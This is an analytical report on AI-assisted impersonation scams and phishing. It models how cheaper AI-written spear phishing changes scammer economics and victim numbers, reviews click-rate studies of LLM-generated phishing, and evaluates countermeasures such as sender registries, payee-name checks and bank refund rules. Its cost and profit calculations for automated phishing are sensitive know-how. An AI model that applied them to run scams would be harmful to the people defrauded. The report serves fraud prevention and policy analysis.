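The 1.7-point difference in Ho's trial matters little to an employer if an attacker needs only one employee to click. If 20 employees get a phishing email and each has the average chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% without training and 92% with it. The difference matters more in consumer fraud, where each victim loses their own money and the number of victims is important. A fall from 13.8% to 12.0% would mean about one-eighth fewer victims, if clicking led to a loss equally often in both groups.

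Short online lessons also take little time. The gains fade within weeks or months, so people would need to repeat the lessons, but a monthly lesson of four and a half minutes would take less than an hour a year. It would make sense to start with people who know least about scams. The troll quiz suggests they have the most to learn, and in Yu's study they were the most likely to trust the caller. But none of these trials tested a monthly schedule, and people who ignore a lesson at work might ignore it at home too.

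Simulated attacks can distress people in ways that an ordinary lesson doesn't. Tolsdorf and colleagues surveyed 530 hospital staff who had used the fake login page. Sixty percent said they were at least moderately scared, 41% felt shame and 25% felt hostile. The respondents were volunteers, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. A practice exercise like Robb and Wendel's lets people make the same mistakes without anyone deceiving them.

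## What does the evidence predict for AI impersonation at scale?

The experiments so far mostly measured how often people notice one or a few fakes. Scammers who use AI can send many more fakes and keep up many more conversations. A forecast therefore also needs estimates of how many attempts reach people and how often a successful deception ends in a payment.

### From attempts to victims

A simple model multiplies four quantities:

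$$\text{expected victims} = N \times r \times m \times p$$

The expected number of victims is N × r × m × p, where N is the number of attempts, r is the chance that the target replies or clicks, m is the chance that someone who does so doesn't notice the fake in time, and p is the chance that someone who hasn't noticed pays. AI makes it cheaper to raise N, and it may raise r by adding personal details and m by writing fluent, attentive replies. Researchers know least about p, since no experiment can ethically take people's savings.

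For a single target, suppose that Maya's aunt catches 90% of the fakes she meets, and that 50 reach her. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that she misses at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

If 1% of misses lead to a payment, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of costing her money, and over 50 attempts the chance of a loss is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

So she will almost certainly be fooled at some point but will probably not lose money. Catching 95% of fakes would roughly halve her risk of losing money. If 0.1% of the fakes she missed led to a payment, instead of 1%, that risk would fall to about 0.5%, even if she got no better at spotting fakes.

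The weakest assumption is independence. Some people are easier to fool than others, and someone who believes one fake bank message will probably believe a similar one. In the extreme case, a tenth of people miss every fake and everyone else catches them all. The average person still misses 10%, but the forecast changes as attempts increase:

| Share of people who lose money | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
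|---|---|---|
| Everyone misses 10% of fakes | 4.9% | 39% |
| A tenth of people miss every fake, the rest miss none | 4.0% | 9.9% |

At 50 attempts, the two cases predict nearly the same number of victims. At 500, the independent version predicts about four times as many, because in the other version most people won't be deceived however many messages they receive.

Survey data suggest that reality lies between the two. Gallup reports that 24% of American adults have been scammed at some point, including 10% who have been scammed more than once. If scams hit people at random, only about 3% would have been scammed more than once. Some of the excess is due to age, since older people have had more years to be scammed, and some may be due to scammers going back to people who have already paid.

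The model also treats the four quantities as independent, but they affect one another. People who get more fakes may answer fewer of them, and a near miss can make someone warier. Scammers can also choose a message that fewer people answer if those who do are more likely to pay.

### Which targets are worth pursuing

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used that last possibility to explain why scammers tell stories that most people recognise as scams. In an online collection of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but when someone replies, a person has to write back, perhaps for weeks, and most people who reply never pay. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would have become suspicious later, so the scammer spends time mainly on the most promising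 targets.

Herley's rule for the scammer is to pursue a target only if the expected gain exceeds the expected waste. If P is the chance of success, G the net profit from a success and C the cost of an attempt, this means

$$P \cdot G > (1-P) \cdot C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

If a victim pays $2,000 in total and each attempt costs $50 of someone's time, the scammer should pursue only targets with a better than 2.5% chance of paying. If AI cuts the cost to $0.50, the threshold falls to 0.025%.

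How many more victims that produces depends on how well the scammer can pick targets. Herley models this in the same way as signal detection, with two overlapping bell curves, one for people who would pay if pursued and one for everyone else. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would pay, and that the scammer can tell the two groups apart with a d' of about 1.8, which Herley uses as one of his examples. For every million people, the best strategy then gives:

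| | Attempt costs $50 | Attempt costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| People pursued | 38 | About 79,000 |
| Victims | 1.6 | 66 |
| Potential victims who escape | 98 | 34 |
| Profit | About $1,200 | About $92,000 |

Cutting the cost by a factor of 100 multiplies the victims by about 40 and the people pursued by about 2,000. These numbers depend on their assumptions and account for no limit except cost, but they illustrate why unwanted contact could rise far more than the number of victims.

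Cheaper attempts should also change whom scammers approach and how. If 1% of attempts succeed, scammers need to take more than $5,000 from each victim to profit when an attempt costs $50, but just over $50 when it costs $0.50, so people with small savings become worth pursuing. Scammers also have less reason to use absurd stories to filter out skeptical people, or to drop targets who express doubts, as the workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed said they did.

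Lower costs per attempt also help small operators. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average and has a 37% chance of finding no victims in the first 1,000. Those failures would cost $20,000 at $20 an attempt, which may end the business, but $500 at $0.50 an attempt.

### How well AI-written phishing works

The best measurements of AI's effect on r come from spear phishing. Three studies compared AI-written emails with both generic phishing and emails written by skilled people. These are the shares of recipients who clicked:

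| Study | People | Generic emails | AI-written emails | Emails by skilled humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues (2024) | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues (2026) | About 7,700 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested phishing emails written by GPT-4, which did better than generic ones but much worse than emails people wrote using a set of rules for exploiting mental shortcuts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system that searched the web for each target and wrote the email without help. Its click-through rate matched that of human experts, and letting a person correct the AI's work raised the rate only to 56%.

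That result doesn't prove that AI equals human experts, though people have often read it that way. The comparison was uneven because the AI wrote a separate email for each person, while the human experts sent one email, an invitation to join a research project, to their whole group. Each group had about 25 people, so the AI's true click rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The participants were recruited at and around universities. They had told the researchers where they studied or worked and expected targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more likely to click than most people.

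Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test as part of a university's phishing awareness training. Their system used each person's email address to search for public information, then wrote a message based on what it found. These emails got about two and a half times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or an AI had written the generic ones, so the gain came from the personal details rather than AI's writing style. Emails personalised by people got far more clicks still, with a click rate of 24.2%. This is the best evidence available on click rates.

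Personal details can make phishing emails more persuasive, but they have to be right. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their jobs. Each email used one of four levels of detail, from the workplace alone up to a colleague's name and a shared project. Each extra level raised the odds that a worker would say they'd click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But details that were wrong, vague or out of place made people suspicious. Czybik and colleagues found the highest click rates among people with a low to medium amount of public information, so knowing more about a target doesn't always help an attacker.

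Francia's participants knew that the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so the study can't predict real clicks. But among people who didn't intend to click, those whose emails were more personal were less likely to report them and more likely just to delete them. That weakens the reporting that workplaces rely on for defence, especially because a personalised email may have only one recipient.

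In other comparisons, AI-written messages also did as well as human-written ones or slightly better. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university did as well as those written by communications professionals. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports that AI messages fooled people about 28% of the time, against 21% for human-written ones. Participants correctly identified whether AI or a person wrote a message 52% of the time, so they could hardly have used AI authorship as a warning sign.

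### What an attack costs and earns

When Heiding and colleagues timed themselves, researching a target and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes. They use the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour for a scammer abroad, which puts the cost of that work at about $3.10. The AI did it for roughly four cents. Czybik and colleagues put their cost at about three cents an email, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of the writing alone at $0.002 to $0.004. The hundredfold fall in cost in the example above is therefore realistic, at least for a first email.

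To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful phish brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to money. On their own click rate, the expected takings per AI-written email are

$$0.538 \times 0.0235 \times 136 \approx 1.72 \text{ dollars}$$

After subtracting five cents in costs and a minute of the scammer's time, valued at Russian wages, this comes to about $95 an hour. Under the same assumptions, emails written by human experts lose money because each takes half an hour.

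At Czybik's click rate of 10%, revenue falls to $0.32 an email and profit to about $11 an hour, so a scammer who could earn an average American wage would do better in an ordinary job. Heiding and colleagues estimated that building the system costs about $16,000. A scammer abroad would recover that after emailing some 10,000 people, or about 90,000 at the 10% click rate. By this calculation, AI phishing is still profitable, but only at a large scale.

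The 2.35% is the least certain number. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for how often a click leads to a theft, so they borrowed the rate at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers. They also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, so their profit estimates are probably too high.

### What the loss figures show

If AI were already multiplying the number of victims, losses should be rising fast. The main American figures differ widely, partly because they count different things. Fortune reports three of them, drawn from complaints to the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and from the FTC's estimate of true losses. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) gives the FBI's total for 2024. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises a Consumer Federation of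 America report that scales up the FBI's figures to allow for unreported crime.

| Measure of US losses | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the FTC | About $13 billion | $15.9 billion |
| Reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion | About $21 billion |
| Gallup's survey estimate | – | $68 billion |
| Consumer Federation estimate | About $118 billion | $148.2 billion |
| FTC estimate including unreported losses | Nearly $200 billion | – |

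(The FBI figure for 2025 is worked out from the Consumer Federation's, and the FTC's and the Federation's figures for 2024 from the growth rates given.)

Reported losses rose by about a quarter in a year, which is fast but not clearly faster than before. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI counts of phishing complaints that rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, or about 27% a year, and ChatGPT appeared only near the end of that period. The comparison is rough because complaints and dollars are different measures. Still, fraud was already growing quickly without AI, so AI may not account for all of the recent rise.

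Reported losses also depend on how many victims report. If the FTC's estimate is right, people reported only about 6% of their losses in 2024. An increase to 8% would produce the whole 25% rise without any additional fraud, and publicity about scams could easily change people's willingness to report. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) covers a poll and a survey on underreporting.

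Surveys avoid that problem, but a few very large losses can distort their estimates. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that 15 million Americans were victims in 2025. More than half of the reported scams cost $500 or less, yet the average loss was $5,578, so a small number of very large losses make up much of the total. In a hypothetical survey of 10,000 adults, one person reporting a $1 million loss would add about $26 billion to the national estimate. Herley warned in 2012 that widely circulated estimates of online crime were little better than speculation, partly because of such surveys.

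Estimates also depend on who counts as a victim. The security company F-Secure estimates that 40 million Americans fell victim to scams in a year, according to TechRadar's *Scams are getting so much more efficient*, but it found that only 52% of victims lost money. That would be about 21 million people, much closer to Gallup's number.

### How much fraud involves AI

The Consumer Federation scaled up FBI data to estimate that AI-enabled fraud caused $6.3 billion in losses in 2025, the first year for which the data made such an estimate possible. That is about 4% of its estimate of all losses, but the true share is probably much higher.

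The FBI relies on what victims tell it, and victims of text scams rarely know how the messages were written. If a is the true share of scams that involve AI, H the share of victims of AI scams who say so, and F the share of other victims who wrongly blame AI, then

$$\text{reported share} = aH + (1-a)F$$

In Yan and colleagues' team experiment, people labeled 31.7% of their AI teammates and 27.6% of their human teammates as AI. If scam victims judged the same way, the share of scams reported as AI would be between 28% and 32%, whether scammers used AI in none of them or all of them. Victims who aren't asked about AI when they file a complaint would mention it less often, which would lower the reported share but make it no more informative. Workers in scam compounds now routinely use ChatGPT, as Gressel and colleagues found, and almost none of their victims could have known.

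AI companies' reports of banned accounts are good evidence that misuse happens, but poor evidence of how much money victims lose. A company can see requests made through its own service, but not what people do with models they have downloaded and run themselves. A request to polish a friendly message looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or a lonely person. Even when a company identifies and bans a scammer, it usually can't tell whether anyone paid.

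Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI wouldn't show how much of the loss AI caused. A scammer who translates a message with a chatbot might otherwise have used an older translation program. Suppose every scammer used AI and it raised their success rate from 21% to 28%, as in the BYU study. AI would be involved in all the losses but responsible for only a quarter of them, plus any from the extra attempts it made possible. Counts that don't separate AI translation from AI-run conversations aren't enough to work out AI's contribution.

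### Steep rise or continued growth

The argument for a steep rise is that AI automates the parts of fraud that used to need a person. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* lists five phases of phishing, from collecting targets to improving the emails, and argues that language models can automate all of them. It predicts a drastic increase in the quantity and quality of phishing.

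Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, divides attacks into scalable ones, whose cost hardly grows with the number of targets, and non-scalable ones, which need effort for each person. Ordinary phishing is scalable. Herley classed spear phishing as non-scalable, along with the "stuck in London" scam, in which someone takes over an account and asks its owner's friends for emergency money. At three cents a target, spear phishing is now scalable. The London scam, which is essentially what happens to Maya's aunt, could become scalable too if AI can search the stolen messages and keep up the conversation.

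Spear phishing also has plenty of room to grow. Czybik and colleagues cite a figure from the security company Barracuda that it makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If cost has kept its share of phishing emails so small, cheaper personalisation should raise it.

The argument for a limit on AI fraud is that stolen money is hard to cash out. Herley points out that stealing a bank password is easy, but banks can reverse most transfers. Thieves therefore need "money mules", people who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form that no one can reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before transactions start to fail, so the supply of mules limits this kind of fraud, and AI doesn't obviously provide more of them.

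This limit is weaker for impersonation scams than for password theft, because the victims send the money themselves. Many now send cryptocurrency, which Fortune says can be hard to trace. Cryptocurrency accounted for more than half of the losses reported to the FBI for 2025. Breaking up an operation also doesn't necessarily stop it. Associated Press and FRONTLINE reporters traced one widower's $800,000 loss to a compound in Myanmar. Local authorities have since destroyed much of the compound, but many of its operations moved elsewhere.

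Another limit on automation is the need for a person to ask for the money. In the AI-run romance-baiting scam that Gressel and colleagues envisage, a human operator takes over at that point, according to KnowBe4's *AI Chatbots Are More Effective at Building Trust Than Human Scammers*. In the compound division where 87% of the staff handled contact and trust-building, automating all of that work would cut the labour per victim about eightfold, far less than a hundredfold. In Herley's formula, this would still lower the cost from $50 to about $6.50 and the threshold from 2.5% to about 0.33%. An AI that could also get victims to pay would remove the limit.

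Attention limits mass messages most. U.S. News' *Survey* (2026) found that nearly half of Americans get scam messages every day. Someone who deals with only a few unfamiliar messages a day will ignore the rest. Once people reach that point, doubling N roughly halves r, so the number of victims stays about the same while scammers compete for the same targets. Delivery also costs money, because spam filters block internet domains that send too much mail. Heiding and colleagues allow a cent per email for buying new domains.

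The evidence so far fits continued growth in fraud better than a sudden surge. The cost of a tailored first email has fallen about a hundredfold, while reported losses have grown by only about a quarter a year. But the 2025 figures mostly reflect scammers using AI as a writing aid, so we can't infer from them what happens when AI runs whole conversations. Gressel and colleagues' experiment suggests AI could do that for at least a week.

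Sending more bulk messages should add relatively few victims, because people already ignore most of the ones they get. AI should make the largest difference in scams that depend on a long or well-informed conversation, which were limited mainly by labour, including scams in languages that few scammers speak. Signs of this would be more hijacked accounts whose fake owners can chat convincingly, more long scams aimed at people with modest savings, and more scammers who keep going after a target has expressed doubt. F-Secure found that exposure to scams was growing more slowly while the number of victims losing money more than doubled. This may be an early hint of such a change, although the figures come from a survey and F-Secure sells protection against scams.

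### The cost of doubting genuine messages

The model counts the losses of people who are too trusting, but not those of people who are too suspicious and ignore a hospital, an employer or a real relative in trouble. Claims Journal describes Americans screening calls, ignoring messages and wondering whether an urgent request from their phone company is real. In Lindberg (2026), *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks*, the caller-identification company Truecaller reports a survey of 1,614 adults and claims that scam calls and texts are causing a "communication paralysis" that makes people lose money and relationships. Truecaller sells a remedy for unwanted calls, so its account needs independent confirmation, but there is little other research on the harm from too much suspicion.

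In a rough calculation, Gallup's estimate of $68 billion in annual losses, spread over about 265 million American adults, comes to some 70 cents per adult per day. Suppose the average adult gets one scam message and one genuine message from an unfamiliar sender each day. In the first section, the trusting judge missed 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 15% of genuine messages, while the suspicious judge missed 30% and wrongly flagged 40%. A trusting person who became suspicious would halve their expected loss, saving 35 cents a day, but would reject one more genuine message every four days. The change is worthwhile only if rejecting a genuine message costs less than about $1.40 on average, or about $4 using the FTC's much higher estimate of losses.

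Most unfamiliar messages, such as a delivery notice or a survey, probably matter less than that, but a job offer or a call from a doctor matters far more. Potential losses also vary widely around the average, and a person who could lose their life savings has good reason to be more careful than someone who would lose $200.

The calculation assumes that a suspicious person ignores the message, but if Maya's aunt phones Maya to check, she loses only two minutes to a false alarm.

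## Which checks outside the conversation have reduced fraud?

If Maya's aunt calls the number she already has for Maya, the check works equally well whether a clumsy thief or the best language model wrote the message, because the impostor doesn't control that number.

Suppose that 1% of such requests are fake. Maya would deny sending 95% of the fakes (in the other 5%, the thief has taken over her phone too) and, by mistake, one in 1,000 of her own requests. If she denies sending this one, the chance that it is a fraud is about 91%. At the same base rate, only 1.7% of the messages flagged by the suspicious judge in the first section, who relied on the text alone, were fake. That figure falls towards 1% as fakes become harder to tell from genuine messages, but the 91% stays the same because it doesn't depend on the writing.

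But the aunt has to think of calling, and a good impersonation gives her no reason to. Each check also covers only some routes, and scammers can switch to others. A rough way to put this together is

$$\text{net reduction in fraud} = c \times u \times e \times (1-\delta)$$

where c is the share of frauds that pass through the point where the check operates, u is how often anyone carries it out, e is how often it then stops the fraud, and δ is the share of the stopped fraud that reappears elsewhere. The aunt's phone call has a high e and a low u. When a phone network or a bank checks every message or payment automatically, u is 1, so people who suspect nothing get protection too. These automatic checks tend to have trouble with c and δ instead.

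### Sender names on texts and emails

A text message can show a name instead of a number, and in many countries the sender can type in any name, which makes the name a conventional signal in Donath's sense. Phones group texts by that name, so a thief's message from "MyBank" may land in the same thread as the bank's real ones. A sender registry makes the name much harder to fake, because the phone networks accept it only from the organisation that registered it.

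Singapore set up a registry of SMS sender names in March 2022. The country's telecoms regulator, IMDA, reported 64% fewer SMS scams in the second quarter of 2022 than in the last quarter of 2021. The registry can't account for the whole drop. It was still voluntary, and IMDA (2022) acknowledged that scammers could use any unregistered name. The last quarter of 2021 was also unusually bad, because scammers posing as the bank OCBC sent customers a wave of texts that December. Singapore's banks also stopped putting links in their texts to customers soon afterwards.

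Singapore made registration of SMS sender names compulsory on 31 January 2023. At first, texts from unregistered names arrived under the label "Likely-SCAM". The rules don't cover texts from ordinary mobile numbers, according to a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *IMDA to implement full SMS Sender ID registration from 31 January 2023*. The networks took other measures around the same time, such as filtering scam texts and blocking calls that faked a local number. IMDA counted 12 million such calls blocked in the first nine months of 2023.

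Only about 8% of reported scams came by SMS in mid-2022, so c was small and scammers had many other ways to reach people. Singapore's total scam cases rose by 68% between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, as registration became compulsory. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes continuing phishing through Apple's iMessage from overseas numbers or email addresses made of random characters, neither of which needs a registered name.

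Email has a comparable safeguard. The owner of a domain, such as a bank, can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and a key for checking its digital signature, and can ask other mail systems to reject messages that fail these checks. This stops a thief from using the bank's exact address, but not from registering a lookalike domain or breaking into a real account.

Fraud figures are weak evidence of how much email authentication helps. British victims traced 12% of their losses to email in 2022 and 7% in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. But the share of losses with no known origin grew from 4% to 24% over the same period, so some email fraud may have moved into that category. In Singapore, losses to business email fraud almost tripled, from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million a year later.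 Those cases include both faked addresses and hijacked accounts, and authentication can stop only the faked addresses.

### Matching the payee's name to the account

Even a thief who writes exactly like a builder needs a bank account to receive the money, and that account is rarely in the builder's name. Britain's Confirmation of Payee service compares the name the payer types with the name on the account and warns of a mismatch before the money leaves. The largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, and it now covers over 99% of UK payments, according to FF News.

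The check should work best when the victim means to pay someone real and the thief diverts the money. It should do much less when the victim expects to pay a stranger, such as an online seller or a new partner's "agent". UK Finance's counts of cases fit this:

| Scam | Cases in 2020 | Cases in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoice or changed bank details | 4,721 | 2,305 | −51% |
| Posing as the victim's chief executive | 357 | 197 | −45% |
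| Goods that never arrive | 84,292 | 175,809 | +109% |
| Fake investment | 8,181 | 14,893 | +82% |
| Romance | 2,325 | 6,335 | +172% |

This is suggestive, but much else changed over those five years, including how banks monitored payments and how much people bought online. Some scammers may also have switched from the first two kinds of scam to the others. Vixio, a regulatory news service, reported that the UK regulator believed name checks had prevented an even larger rise in scams. Losses to scams in which victims authorise the payment themselves rose from £421 million in 2020 to £583 million in 2021, so that view depends on a guess about how much they would have risen without the checks.

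How well a name check works also depends on who chooses the name. Users of PayNow, Singapore's instant payment service, could pick a nickname for payers to see, so a scammer could display any name that suited the story. Banks withdrew the feature for retail customers in June 2026.

### Warnings, holds and blocks at the bank

Banks can also look for signs that a payment is unusual for the customer or that the receiving account belongs to a money mule. They can then show a specific warning, hold the payment or call the customer. Since October 2024, UK law has let them hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before.

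Stopping a payment before it leaves matters because banks recover little afterwards. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, found that the sending bank recovered 16% of the value of refundable claims. (An APP, or authorised push payment, is a bank transfer that the victim makes.) Banks told the evaluators that they had moved from flagging every large payment to weighing the type of scam, the amount and the customer's risk. In serious cases, specialist staff call the customer to "break the spell". One firm that had added payment holds, clearer name checks and warning screens reported losses about 50% below its own forecast, but Frontier Economics didn't estimate how much each control contributed.

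Bank branch staff can sometimes notice signs of fraud that software can't detect. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, they learn to spot customers who may be under a scammer's influence and call the police. In one 2025 case, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came in to withdraw another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in their van. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million in losses in 2025 through 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 a call. The total assumes that the customers would otherwise have paid and didn't pay later by another route. It also leaves out the number of false alarms.

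A warning may not be enough for victims who are sure that they are helping a partner. Since July 2025, a Singapore law has let police restrict a person's bank accounts. According to Singapore Legal Advice, it is meant for people who refuse to believe that they are being deceived. An order suspends transfers, cash machines and credit, though the person can still withdraw living expenses, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*. It lasts 30 days, and police can renew it five times.

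Police had issued only 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They had lifted one because the person no longer seemed at risk. Two others had ended only because they reached the limit of five extensions, so half a year may not have been long enough for those people. Twelve orders are too few to have affected the national figures.

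Singapore's scam cases fell by 27.6% in 2025 and were 14.4% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Police credit several measures, including disrupted phone lines, tighter rules for platforms and prosecutions, so it is unclear how much the bank controls contributed. Some scammers seem to have avoided those controls by having victims hand over cash, gold, luxury watches or bank cards in person. These handovers are common in scams by people posing as government officials. Such scams rose by 123.6% in 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026), then fell by 23% in the first half of 2026.

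### Making banks repay victims

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most individuals, very small businesses and charities that lose money to scams by domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were not cautious enough, but they can do neither if a customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to avoid.

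Having to refund victims gives banks a reason to prevent fraud. The half paid by the receiving bank matters most, because before the rule that bank generally lost nothing when a thief collected money through one of its accounts. Now it has a reason to look for these mule accounts, and a short supply of them limits fraud even when messages are cheap to send.

Frontier Economics estimated that after the reimbursement rule took effect, fraud losses on Faster Payments, the main domestic payment system, were 21% lower than in 2023, a drop of about £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. The Payment Systems Regulator attributed the whole fall to its policy in its announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. Frontier Economics concluded only that the policy drove the fall "at least partially", because the rule applied to every bank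 at once and left no comparison group.

Their main evidence for a causal effect is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by 52–94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Some of this would have happened anyway, because unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average. But the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much fraud as the best, too large a gap to be mostly luck. Firms that had not previously belonged to the voluntary refund scheme also told interviewers that the prospect of paying had prompted new investment.

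*UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports UK Finance figures showing that losses rose 19% in 2025 and another 22% in the first half of 2026. These figures seem to contradict the findings above, but UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the money was sent. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 date from before the rule.

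That explains only part of the gap. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total barely changed, from £352 million in 2023 to £355 million in 2025. Its figures also include payments abroad and by larger businesses, which the refund rule doesn't cover. So fraud seems to have fallen where banks had to pay for it, but not overall. Losses to advance-fee scams, such as deposits for cars or holiday homes that don't exist, then rose by 73% in the first half of 2026, and people usually discover these scams sooner than investment scams. Frontier Economics studied only the first year, and its estimate may not hold for the second.

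Some of the fraud probably moved. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts, which banks don't have to refund, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million rise, δ would be about 0.53 (39 divided by 73). Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, and the 21% estimate already includes many of them.

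Payment Systems Regulator (2026) found no sign that people had become significantly less cautious, although critics had predicted that refunds would make them careless. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, though some told the evaluators that the standard is hard to apply. Refunds may have had little effect on caution partly because few people know about the rule. Only 24% did in a January 2025 survey, and carelessness could grow as more people learn about it.

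Banks refunded victims 65% of all the losses that Frontier Economics examined, up from 54%, though the rate ranged from 21% to 94% between firms. American victims have far less protection. Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026) report in *Scams in the US are at a record high* that US banks are rarely liable for payments that customers authorise, and that some victims had their accounts frozen or closed.

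### Duties on platforms, phone companies and dating apps

Most scams start outside the bank. According to UK Finance, 66% of British cases in 2025 started on online platforms, and these made up 32% of losses. UK Finance wants technology and phone companies to share the cost, which would benefit its members, but some evidence suggests that platforms could do more. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

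Australia has gone furthest in law. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, its Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, sets fines of up to A$50 million per breach, and lets victims sue. In May 2026, the government named the first sectors covered by the law. It's too early to tell whether the law has reduced fraud, because most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from ASIC, the regulator responsible for the banks.

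Singapore puts duties on designated large online services and has ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation. Scam cases involving the designated services fell by 14.1% in the first half of 2026, which police say demonstrates the value of such safeguards. Over the same period, all scam cases fell by 14.4%, and those that began with a phone call fell by 49%. The duties may well have helped, but these figures don't show that scams fell faster on the designated services than elsewhere. Results also varied widely between services, with cases falling by 36% on Facebook and rising by 17% on Carousell, an online marketplace.

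Dating apps matter most for romance scams, but according to GASA's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, the November 2025 draft of Australia's rules left them out. Some apps compare users' profile photos with a short selfie video. This makes stolen photos harder to use, but a scammer can still pass with their own face, or perhaps with a swapped one like those the compounds use on video calls. The dating company also can't see what happens after the target moves to another app.

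For the same reason, a dating company's own figures on its checks are weak evidence about fraud. The company can count the profiles it blocks or the complaints it receives, but not the money users lose months later on WhatsApp. Better evidence would come from comparing romance fraud losses in places where an app had introduced compulsory checks with losses in places where it had not yet.

### Call-backs, second approvals and code words

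The consumer group Which? advises people to verify a claim directly with the person or organisation, using trusted contact details. This is expert advice, not a trial result. The details need to come from outside the message, because a fraudster can include a phone number they control.

In the first half of 2026, 391 people in Singapore reported to police that they had lost money or access to their accounts after scammers wrote to them from a friend's hijacked WhatsApp account. Victims typically discovered the fraud when they checked with the real friend, but by then they had already paid. People who called first and paid nothing are mostly missing from the police records, so nobody can work out from them how many losses call-backs prevent.

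Some of the growth in this kind of scam may come from scammers who switched from phone calls. Cases in which a caller posed as a friend fell from 1,052 to 353 in a year, while cases of impersonating friends and others on social media and messaging apps rose from 397 to 587. Even if the whole increase came from scammers who switched, it would offset only about 27% of the fall in phone cases.

Automatic prompts could raise u. Singapore's main banks now send a notification through their app whenever they phone a customer. If a caller claims to be from the bank and no notification appears, the customer has a reason to hang up without judging the caller's manner.

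Firms can require a second person to approve a large payment or a change of bank details. If p₁ is the chance that the first employee believes a fake request, and p₂ is the chance that the second approves it once the first has, then

$$P(\text{fraud paid}) = p_1 \times p_2$$

If two employees independently check a fraudulent payment request and each has a 20% chance of approving it, the fraud gets through 4% of the time. But if the second employee only glances at the same email and trusts the first's judgement, their chance of approving it might be 80%, and the fraud gets through 16% of the time. The second employee adds most by phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract. The call takes little work, and the average loss per case is about £28,000 in British chief-executive frauds and S$219,000 in Singapore's business email cases. The 20% and 80% approval rates are invented, and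 the recommendation rests on this arithmetic.

Security advisers also suggest that families agree on a code word. It works like the test question about something never written down, but the family chooses it in advance, so a thief shouldn't be able to find it in old messages. Once Maya types it into a chat, however, anyone who later breaks into her account can read it, so it is safer to say it aloud or replace it after each use. People may also forget it, or be afraid to ask for it when a relative seems desperate. Like the call-back, a code word has expert advice and sound reasoning behind it, but these don't show that it has reduced fraud.

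### Ranking the evidence

| Measure | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Making banks repay victims | Independent evaluation found covered losses 21% lower | No comparison group, and some fraud moved |
| 2. SMS sender registry | 64% fewer SMS scams in two quarters | Bad starting quarter, other measures, total scams rose |
| 3. Payee-name checks | Invoice scams halved in five years | Much else changed |
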